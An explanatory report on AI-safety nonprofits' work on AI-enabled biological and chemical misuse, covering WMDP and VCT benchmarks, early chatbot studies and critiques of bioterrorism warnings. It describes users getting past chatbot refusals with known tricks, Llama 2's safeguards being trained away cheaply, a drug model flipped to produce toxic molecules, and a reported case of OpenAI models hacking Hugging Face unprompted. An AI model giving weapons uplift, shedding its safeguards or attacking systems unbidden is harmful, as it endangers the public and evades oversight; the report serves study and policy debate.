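# AI-safety nonprofits that work on biological and chemical misuse

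## Which AI-safety nonprofits work on biological and chemical misuse?

AI-safety nonprofits exist mainly to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. Several also work on the narrower risk that AI systems could help people make biological or chemical weapons. They write tests of what AI models know about such weapons, study ways to keep that knowledge out of models, and press lawmakers for safeguards. The leading example is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks.

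The Center for AI Safety's *About us* page lists research, field-building and advocacy. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety through courses, fellowships and a computing cluster that about 20 research labs use. A separate organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying. It is a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for nonprofits that may lobby as their main activity. According to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings, the fund dates from July 2023 and had two employees and revenue of $718,870 in that first year. The fund now names four policy priorities. Two concern AI chips and computing power, and one concerns international cooperation. Biology would come under the fourth, preventing malicious use of AI.

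CAIS is known for two tests in this field. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which CAIS released in 2024 with the data company Scale AI. The other is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 test of laboratory troubleshooting that CAIS built with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Biology is a small part of CAIS's output, though. None of the four technical papers on its home page in autumn 2026 is about biology; they cover cheating by AI agents, political manipulation, AI wellbeing and the automation of remote work. Its policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, was still one of the people warning of a biological incident in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report of September 2026.

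### The other AI-safety nonprofits

Six more groups have done something on biological misuse, and the amounts vary a great deal.

EleutherAI has done the most technical work. It began in 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, became a nonprofit institute in 2023 and has 15 staff. It is only loosely an AI-safety nonprofit, since safety is one of its three lines of work. It came to biology through its interest in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block questions and watch for abuse, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy, and whoever holds the copy can train away its refusals. The problem is pressing because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert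 review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's project with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, therefore tried to keep weapons-related biology out of a model's training data from the start.

GovAI, a research institute that advises governments and companies, studies the subject through expert judgement. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its researchers examined which AI capabilities experts think would actually raise biological risk. Its site carries a forecasting study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, whose co-authors include two SecureBio scientists. Epoch AI, which measures trends in the industry, has reviewed how eight developers test their models for biological risk. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), a second-hand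 account, reports that three public tests dominated. CAIS helped develop two of them, WMDP and VCT, even if this work is a sideline for it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, works in biology mainly on gene synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA and the customers who place them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked the White House for screening rules that reach beyond federally funded work. The Future of Life Institute, an older advocacy group, has worked with the Federation of American Scientists. Hamza Chaudhry, the institute's lead on AI and national security, wrote one of three background papers for an event on AI and biology (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

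FAR.AI is a borderline case. It does AI-safety research and runs conferences, and its clearest contribution on biology is hosting and publishing *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk in which Bryce Cai of SecureBio explained his group's tests to an AI-safety audience. It also runs a programme with EleutherAI on safer training of open-weight models.

| Nonprofit | Main business | Work on biological misuse |
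|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Open AI models and research on them | Trains models on data without weapons-related biology |
| GovAI | Research on AI policy | Studies which AI capabilities would raise biological risk |
| Epoch AI | Measuring trends in AI | Reviewed eight developers' biological-risk tests |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Policy advocacy | Campaigns for gene synthesis screening |
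| Future of Life Institute | Advocacy on severe risks from technology | Contributed a paper on AI and biology |
| FAR.AI | AI-safety research and conferences | Gives biology test-builders a platform |

### How a biosecurity nonprofit differs

SecureBio, which turns up repeatedly in this work, aims to prevent catastrophic pandemics, natural or engineered, and sees AI as one of several things that could increase the danger. Its co-founder, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, set out a plan to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, detect outbreaks early and defend people physically. Its work therefore extends beyond AI safety. Its detection arm, which SecureBio says began at MIT in 2021, looks for unknown pathogens by sequencing genetic material in bulk. SecureBio also helped create SecureDNA, a free service for screening DNA orders that is now an independent Swiss foundation. In the past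 it worked on protective equipment and on ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air.

Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) also lists its grant of $4 million over three years under biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, a separate heading from AI.

That distinction has since become less clear. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team grew because AI companies wanted help finding out what their models could do in biology, and that it tripled in size in 2025. They add that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in risk frameworks or model cards. A model card, also called a system card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. It can lack detail, and EleutherAI complains that developers who mention filtering their training data never explain how. SecureBio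 now also licenses its tests to AI companies and works under contract for the US government. It still differs from CAIS mostly in expertise. SecureBio employs virologists and other biologists, while CAIS is a machine-learning group that has to bring in such people, which largely explains why the two work together.

### The terms

Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate science and weapons-making. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told the Financial Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A developer that blocks all of it therefore hinders legitimate work too. Anthropic's leading model in September 2026, Fable, passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, and presumably most of the people asking were students,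 doctors and researchers.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet. A model that can recite a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook and can follow it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that early sceptics made this argument about search engines. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replied in that article that typing one question and getting a synthesised answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* uses "uplift" more loosely, for the extent to which a model helps with dangerous work at all, which drops the comparison and makes uplift easier to find.

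Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If laboratory biology depends heavily on it, a chatbot full of facts will not help a beginner much, but people disagree about how heavily it does. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down from running SecureBio's AI team, Donoughe claims that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their know-how into words. He spent 16 years as a research biologist, so his view deserves some weight, but he gives no figures to support it. He also has a stake in it, because the team he ran specialises in written tests of practical skill, which only make sense if a good part of that skill can be written down.

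The kind of AI also matters. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, answer in ordinary prose and can be used by anyone. Biological design tools are specialised programs that predict the shape of a protein, propose new proteins or estimate what a mutation would do. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. These tools are made for experts. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the AlphaFold database and could not do anything with the results. Roughly, chatbots give existing skills to more people, whereas design tools could let skilled people make something new. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the think tank RAND, notes that scientists have used AI models to design entirely new viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

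AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with other software, may combine these models with protein-design tools, but they have not fully done so. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents in SecureBio's tests could operate protein-design tools but were unreliable over workflows with many steps. Some experts in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), saw a pause in efforts to connect language models to these tools, possibly out of caution at Anthropic and OpenAI. WMDP, VCT and EleutherAI's filtering all deal with language models.

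### From intention to attack

An attack has to pass through several stages, and a chatbot matters much more at some than at others. In general terms:

1. Intention. Somebody has to want to kill a lot of people this way, and hardly anyone does. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, Transformer points out, yet its deadliest modern attack with a biological weapon is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. A chatbot does not supply a motive. Even so, Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on layered defences from RAND (2026), counts motivation among the barriers that AI is lowering.
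2. Knowledge and planning. This is where a chatbot can help most directly, because explaining technical literature is what it is good at.
3. Materials and equipment. A chatbot can give advice but cannot hand anything over. The attacker still depends on suppliers, as War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* stresses, and suppliers can check their customers.
4. Laboratory work. A chatbot can suggest why an experiment failed, but somebody has to do the experiment, and tacit knowledge counts for most here. Automation weakens this barrier a little: GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. That was a legitimate project to make a protein more cheaply, in a facility few people can use.
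5. Release. Making a weapon does not guarantee that it works as intended. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 or 14 people, depending on the count. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that the cult never worked out how to release it well, and the toll could otherwise have been in the hundreds or more. Most tests of AI models concentrate on the laboratory and leave this stage out.

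War on the Rocks mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users concealed their country while asking Claude about enhancing pathogens or toxins. But there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026). AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) raised alarm about the VCT results but acknowledged that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

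The RAND report recommends nine safeguards along this path. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one expands the screening of biological materials and customers, two involve detecting misuse of AI models and sharing the warning signs, and three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks. AI-safety nonprofits work mainly on restricting access to information and, through DNA screening, to materials. They leave outbreak detection to groups like SecureBio.

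### Chemical weapons

Chemical misuse passes through the same stages, but a nerve agent cannot copy itself and spread from person to person as a virus can. The harm is therefore limited by how much of it the attackers make and how well they deliver it. Because the worst chemical attack would be terrible but local, while the worst biological attack could cause a pandemic, organisations that exist to prevent global catastrophes have a strong reason to put biology first.

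The nonprofits have focused mostly on biology. WMDP has a chemistry section, but VCT is about virology, EleutherAI filtered out biology, and every project in the table above is biological. Gene synthesis screening, the main policy demand, doesn't address chemical weapons, which contain no genetic material. Government does more of the chemistry testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats chemistry and biology together and finds that models now beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. This division of effort is slightly odd, given that when the Financial Times asked people who work on biological risk for a precedent, several named Aum Shinrikyo's attack with sarin, a chemical weapon.

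## Why did AI-safety groups take up biology?

Four explanations are plausible, and more than one can be true. First, AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics grew out of the same small field. Second, researchers in 2023 could test whether existing chatbots helped with weapons, but had no AI system that could plausibly escape human control. Third, governments had dealt with biological and chemical weapons for a century and knew what to do with a warning about them. Fourth, an AI that turned against people might itself use a pathogen, though there is little sign that this concern drove the groups' early work.

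### A common origin in existential-risk research

Researchers on existential risk were naming both AI and biology as threats well before ChatGPT. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an irreversible collapse or an inescapable dystopia. Ord worked under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a 2008 essay collection that Bostrom co-edited covered both biological warfare and artificial general intelligence.

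Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives his personal numerical estimates of the risks of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He explained several of them in a long interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
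| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together, including others | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought even that margin was too narrow for such a subject, which seems right. Within Ord's margin, engineered pandemics could be as dangerous as AI, and would be much more dangerous than nuclear war even at the low end. Ord gave only one other category the same 1 in 30 estimate as engineered pandemics, a catch-all for unforeseen dangers.

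Natural pandemics rank low because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural risks. The people behind an engineered pandemic may intend mass death, whereas a natural pathogen evolves to spread and kills only as far as that helps it. Ord worried about military programmes and cults that want to kill everyone, and less about accidents in research laboratories. He based his AI figure instead on a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than themselves this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that they will lose control of the future to it.

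The list put the two dangers side by side without connecting them, and MichaelA could not tell whether the AI figure included deliberate misuse. Chatbots gave people a reason to connect the two. If engineered pandemics are dangerous because a few people might want to cause one, even though hardly anyone does, then a chatbot that teaches biology to anyone increases the number of those few who could.

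The common origin also had practical effects, mostly through effective altruism, a movement Ord helped start that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. In 2020 the movement's careers adviser, 80,000 Hours, recommended seven problems to work on, with AI first and catastrophic biological risks second. Effective altruists favor neglected problems, and they saw biological risk as one. Wiblin and colleagues pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four staff and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

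AI safety and biosecurity also shared funders and researchers, which made it easy for AI-safety groups to find biologists with similar worries. Open Philanthropy funded both SecureBio and one of the first chatbot studies, and four of that study's nine authors later co-wrote the WMDP paper.

### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

The first well-known experiment came from outside the AI-safety groups. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference on new science that might affect the weapons treaties. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, to talk about how someone could misuse AI in drug discovery. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to look for medicines, and they wrote afterwards that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

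In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published an experiment with software that generated molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted activity against a disease target and penalizing predicted toxicity. For a talk, they turned the penalty into a reward. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic. The team censored the text, and the editor and reviewers then cut more details before publication.

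Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, therefore rightly treats the experiment as evidence of how easily a medical model can be redirected. It draws no conclusion about whether the molecules would be as poisonous as predicted. The experiment also has little bearing on chatbots, since experts ran it with their own specialised software.

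In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins lists the official responses to publication. White House science and security staff got in touch in March 2022. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, through which countries coordinate export controls on weapons materials. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sent invitations, and the FBI telephoned. Ekins credits publication with getting people to engage with the problem, but he still asks whether the work should have been published.

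Those officials had inherited a long tradition of regulation. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) traces it from the Geneva Protocol of 1925 through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 to later rules on laboratories and materials. An official who heard that AI could help design a nerve agent knew which office was responsible. Probably no office in 2022 would have responded as quickly to a warning that AI might one day escape human control. This is decent evidence that working on weapons gave AI-safety groups easier access to government, though it doesn't prove that they chose the subject for that reason.

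### Two early studies of chatbots

In 2023, the argument about loss of control concerned AI systems that did not exist yet, but anyone could already ask ChatGPT about viruses. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour exercise in an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that experts regard as threats, outlined how scientists obtain such viruses, and pointed to published methods. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them with known tricks. The third, which presented itself as worried about laboratory leaks, met none.

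Soice and colleagues conclude in their abstract that language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identify some. This claim goes well beyond what a classroom exercise can support. They acknowledge that the exercise was qualitative and relied on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. They also concede that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through to causing a pandemic, although they attribute this mainly to how little the public literature reveals about which viruses would cause one.

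The most serious gap, which Peppin and colleagues identify, is that no group worked with search engines alone. The students could use search engines as well as chatbots, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. Later trials included a search-only group.

The recommendations have held up better than the evidence. Soice and colleagues recommended that outside specialists test large models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and that every DNA supplier screen its orders. They estimated that removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. SecureBio's tests, EleutherAI's filtered training data and the campaign for gene synthesis screening each match one of these recommendations.

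Four months later some of the same researchers studied open-weight models in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play a terrorist who wants the 1918 influenza virus and openly says why. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it, so a real attempt would probably fail.

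Participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Meta had trained the ordinary version to refuse such requests, and developers had trained the refusals out of the other, which the study calls "Spicy". The study used these models as stand-ins for future ones, on the reasoning that a future model with excellent safeguards would respond to any dangerous request as the ordinary Llama 2 responded to an obvious terrorist. Researchers could therefore see in 2023 what would happen once somebody removed those safeguards.

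The Spicy version almost always tried to help, whereas the ordinary one almost always refused. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus in one to three hours, though one participant came very close, and people wasted a lot of time on invented facts and references. The researchers then tried it themselves and found that the Spicy version could supply everything important in under an hour to a user who recognised its mistakes, though such a user would already know a good deal of virology.

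The study provides good evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply. Removing them cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million to train the original model. The evidence about capability is weaker because everyone used both versions and could search the web, and again there was no internet-only group. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed chatbots hold information found nowhere else. They argue that chatbots make it quicker to judge whether a plan is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. That is plausible, but a comparison group could have measured the time saved.

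Gopal and colleagues make clear that their conclusion about future models is an extrapolation. They thought that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet too dangerous to release, but that later ones would be. They were right that models would improve, as the UK AI Security Institute's results on laboratory troubleshooting show. Whether that improvement lets a beginner make a virus is a separate question. Both sides cite Kevin Esvelt's estimate that up to 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble an influenza virus, but Gopal and colleagues treat it as a sign of how far the skills have spread, while Peppin and colleagues use it to illustrate how few people have them.

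### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in the same month that the Gopal study appeared. According to the Center for AI Safety's WMDP paper, the order called for an investigation into whether AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Peppin and colleagues add that it named biological threats as a focus for testing. It also set a lower threshold of computing power for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its rules covered smaller models in biology than in other fields.

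Before this, companies and a few academics did most of the testing of AI for weapons knowledge. The order gave the government a role as well, and AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain began to develop their own tests. The American institute had little money for this work, so a nonprofit with a finished test had something useful to offer. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, the newsletter that announced WMDP, reported that a spending deal would cut the budget of the institute's parent agency by 11%.

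CAIS cited the White House executive order on AI as its reason from the start, and both the newsletter and the abstract of the WMDP paper open with it. The paper also objects that AI companies' tests were private, which left outside researchers with nothing to work with, and covered only a few routes to a weapon, so a low score gave little reassurance. It further argues that researchers needed a public test to measure progress on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge.

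Papers often open with whatever policy is topical, so the order is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The interest also predates the order, as WMDP cites 2021 work by Hendrycks and colleagues for the idea that a model without hazardous knowledge is safer even when somebody defeats its refusals. The order was about weapons generally, so it doesn't explain why WMDP concentrates on agents that could cause a pandemic and gives less space to weapons such as anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. WMDP cites Esvelt to support its view that most of the emerging danger comes from transmissible agents, and people who worry about existential risk set their priorities in the same way.

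WMDP also suited CAIS's skills. Hendrycks had led the work on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and WMDP has the same four-option format. Tests more directly related to loss of control already existed, such as whether a model could hack well enough to copy out its own weights, but the WMDP paper describes them as private, manual and very specific. A group good at building public benchmarks could do more with biology questions. WMDP had been public for ten months when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and it no longer depended on the order.

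### A hostile AI that uses biology

Ord thought an engineered pandemic far more dangerous than a natural one because somebody would be trying to cause mass death. An AI with hostile aims would also be trying to do so, even with no human terrorist involved. The two largest named risks in his table, AI and engineered pandemics, could then be a single event.

None of the early experiments tested this. In each, a person chose the goal and the AI system helped. Gopal and colleagues suggest that a future model might devise new ways of causing harm, but they still describe it as tutoring a malicious person. WMDP's biology questions likewise come from thinking about human attackers.

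Some of the remedies would work against both human attackers and a hostile AI. Soice and colleagues argue for filtering training data because a model can neither disclose nor reason with information it lacks. Filtering would keep a human attacker from getting the information from the model and keep a hostile AI from using it. Soice and colleagues also want laboratories that do experiments for hire to check what customers send them, and an AI that can't do physical experiments itself would presumably need such a laboratory. Concern about hostile AI is therefore a coherent explanation for why an AI-safety group would support this work, but the reasons the groups published in 2023 and 2024 were about human attackers.

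### What critics infer about motives

The published criticism is mainly about evidence. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the studies were immature and often speculative, and that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. They describe a flurry of media reports, often featuring the heads of companies and think tanks, that shaped public debate and then policy. On this account, concern spread faster than the research behind it, which could have happened even if everyone involved was sincere. Some of these critics have a stake in the debate because they work for Cohere or Mistral, which publish open-weight models, and Gopal and colleagues had proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes. Others work at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and have no such stake.

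A less charitable explanation is that AI-safety groups chose biology because it is persuasive, since a plague is easier to imagine than a machine with the wrong goals. Some evidence supports this. Both MIT studies based recommendations for national policy on a few hours with a small number of volunteers, and their abstracts are more alarming than their findings. Soice and colleagues say they published because the results worried them enough to want action.

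But the charge doesn't fit SecureBio well. Esvelt was writing about deliberate pandemics before ChatGPT came out, and he added AI to that work later. He and his co-authors on the Gopal study had also advocated open science, and they wrote that they "profoundly regret" findings that weighed against releasing models openly.

This criticism fits CAIS better, because CAIS started from AI and could have chosen another example. Its benchmark did give officials a familiar danger to measure, which may well have been part of why CAIS chose biology. But CAIS could have wanted to persuade people and also believed what it told them. To show bad faith, a critic would need evidence that CAIS thought the biological danger was small and promoted it anyway, and its published papers contain no such evidence.

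## How did bioterrorism become the leading example in warnings about AI?

Nine months before it released WMDP, CAIS had already put bioterrorism at the front of its public warnings. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the ways AI could lead to catastrophe into four categories:

- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause harm on a large scale.
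- AI race: competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.
- Organizational risks: the organisations that build AI have accidents, or let a dangerous system leak.
- Rogue AIs: people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" puts malicious use first among its categories of risk, long before AI systems that nobody can control. Within that category, it covers bioterrorism first, ahead of propaganda and the concentration of power. Bioterrorism is also the subject of the paper's first fictional story, and biosecurity heads its first set of suggestions.

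This order is not a ranking by likelihood. Hendrycks and colleagues give no probability for bioterrorism and say only that some of their catastrophes are more likely than others. They explain in a footnote that they used imagery, stories and a simplified style because the paper, unlike most of their work, was for a wide audience.

Bioterrorism suits warnings told as stories. In one such story, a startup shares a bioengineering model with approved researchers and the model leaks. An extremist group that has failed for years, for lack of expertise, gets hold of it. The model designs a virus, explains how to make it and helps the group overcome every obstacle to obtaining materials and releasing the virus, which spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions. The story is a useful illustration, but it takes for granted most of what people disagree about.

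### One attacker among many

Hendrycks and colleagues start from an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and access to make new pathogens. They assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, which they expect AI assistants to increase by orders of magnitude. Since "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation", even a tiny share of bad actors would be too many. Defenders may also have little time to react. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

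They apply the same reasoning to recklessness. If ten research groups could each publish a powerful biological model and nine think it is too dangerous, the tenth can still publish it, so the least cautious group decides for everyone.

The weak step is the assumption that risk grows in proportion to the number of capable people. The expected number of attacks also depends on what share of those people try and what share of those attempts succeed. If chatbots made a hundred times as many people capable on paper, but the newcomers were only a tenth as likely to succeed as trained scientists, the risk would rise about elevenfold, which is alarming but far less than a hundredfold. Willingness could push the figure in either direction. Few people would spend years on a doctorate to commit murder, so the newcomers might include a larger share who want to. The 30,000 also have laboratories, which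 a chatbot can't supply.

The starting figure also varies. AI Frontiers made the same argument in its 2025 commentary on VCT, but began with "a few hundred" virologists from top programmes and ended with hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Starting from a few hundred people instead of 30,000 makes the increase look roughly a hundred times larger, though only the definition of "capable" has changed.

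### How the example spread

Bioterrorism also comes first in other lists, but these are not independent judgements because they draw on the CAIS paper. BlueDot's *Overview of AI risk exacerbation*, a reading for a course on AI safety, lists it before disinformation, concentrated power and war, and its section on bioterrorism introduces a long excerpt from the CAIS paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* cites the CAIS bioterrorism story by page number.

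*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, instead covers competition between states first and terrorism second, and begins the part on terrorism with bioterrorism. The audience may explain the change, since the paper is about national security and its likely readers think about rival states before cults. CAIS's emphasis has varied with the occasion before. TechSpot's summary of the risks that CAIS was listing in May 2023 began with the risk that AI could perpetuate bias.

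### The one-sentence statement

That summary accompanied news of CAIS's best-known publication, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some professors who study pandemics also signed.

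The sentence compares AI with pandemics but doesn't claim that AI will cause one. Someone who thought chatbots useless to terrorists but feared losing control of a future AI system could sign it, and so could someone with the opposite view. This breadth was deliberate. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble's explanation that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

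Hendrycks used the pandemic comparison in the press release to argue for preparation. He said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard. He claimed separately that AI could help cause a pandemic. In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, Bova (2023) reports an email in which Hendrycks listed AI-made bioweapons among several routes from AI to large-scale harm.

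The headline on CAIS's press release for its 2023 statement put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers could easily confuse this with the weaker claim the signatories had agreed to, that both risks deserve priority. The statement is good evidence that many prominent people took extinction from AI seriously in 2023, but it doesn't show how many of them expected AI to help a bioterrorist.

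### Aum Shinrikyo

People who give these warnings usually cite Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack when they need a real case. Hendrycks and colleagues open their section on malicious use with it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses it to introduce bioterrorism. But the cult had tried biological weapons first and failed.

Most of what outsiders know about that failure comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with key insiders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early research for the study, summarises its first edition. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult tried to produce two biological agents in quantity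 and repeatedly released the results. As far as anyone knows, this harmed no one, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult did kill people with sarin on more than one occasion.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference to the kind of skill involved. At the launch of the study, he said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), which reports the launch, concludes that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

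The Aum case does support the view that knowledge is a barrier. The cult had money, premises, time and a strong desire to kill, but these were not enough. Its chief biologist had trained on viruses and was working with bacteria, so he might have gained from an assistant that can troubleshoot unfamiliar laboratory work. The cult also made some elementary mistakes, such as starting mass production without evidence that it had a dangerous organism, which a competent adviser would have pointed out.

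But the case does not show that better advice would have produced a biological attack. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined because avoiding any one mistake would still have left the cult with several other obstacles, the last of which was spreading the material effectively. Some of the problems also had little to do with knowledge. Aum quickly lost patience with technical difficulties and followed the whims of its leader, Shoko Asahara, so it might well have ignored a chatbot's advice to slow down and check its work.

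Bleek also warns against generalising from one very strange group. This warning applies to reassuring conclusions as much as alarming ones, because a later group might be more competent and Aum kept trying after every failure.

Hendrycks and colleagues go from the sarin deaths to engineered pandemics without mentioning that the cult's own biological weapons had failed, so they use the death toll of a chemical attack to support a warning about a biological threat. They also report 5,800 people "seriously injured", while Transformer reports 50 severe injuries. The larger figure presumably includes everyone with any injury. An honest version of the example would be that a rich and determined group found biological weapons too hard to make in the 1990s, and that AI might make them easier. That version is less frightening but still worth worrying about.

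### The forecast for the coming year

By 2026 the warnings included timeframes. Jason Hausenloy, CAIS's policy lead, told the Financial Times that he was anticipating a "Mythos moment" for biology, meaning an alarm like the one Anthropic's Mythos model had set off over hacking earlier that year. He also raised the possibility of another disruption like July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked without being told to, or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year".

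Hausenloy's forecast, as reported by The Irish Times, is tentative and vague. It describes both events as only "potentially" happening and gives no probability, and "incident" could mean anything from a foiled plot to an epidemic. The forecast would therefore not, strictly speaking, be wrong if nothing happened by the autumn of 2027. In the same article, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, although he thought both scientists and policymakers were unprepared.

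Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after the Aum attack, senior public figures and political scientists in the United States predicted a mass-casualty terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Three decades later, successful biological attacks are still extremely rare. The earlier forecasters weren't thinking about chatbots, so their mistake does not refute Hausenloy, but it is a reason to ask him for a numerical estimate.

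The heads of AI companies now also argue from the number of potential attackers. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that powerful AI will let malicious but otherwise average people draw on its intelligence. He thinks there may be many such people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it.

### Does the example persuade people?

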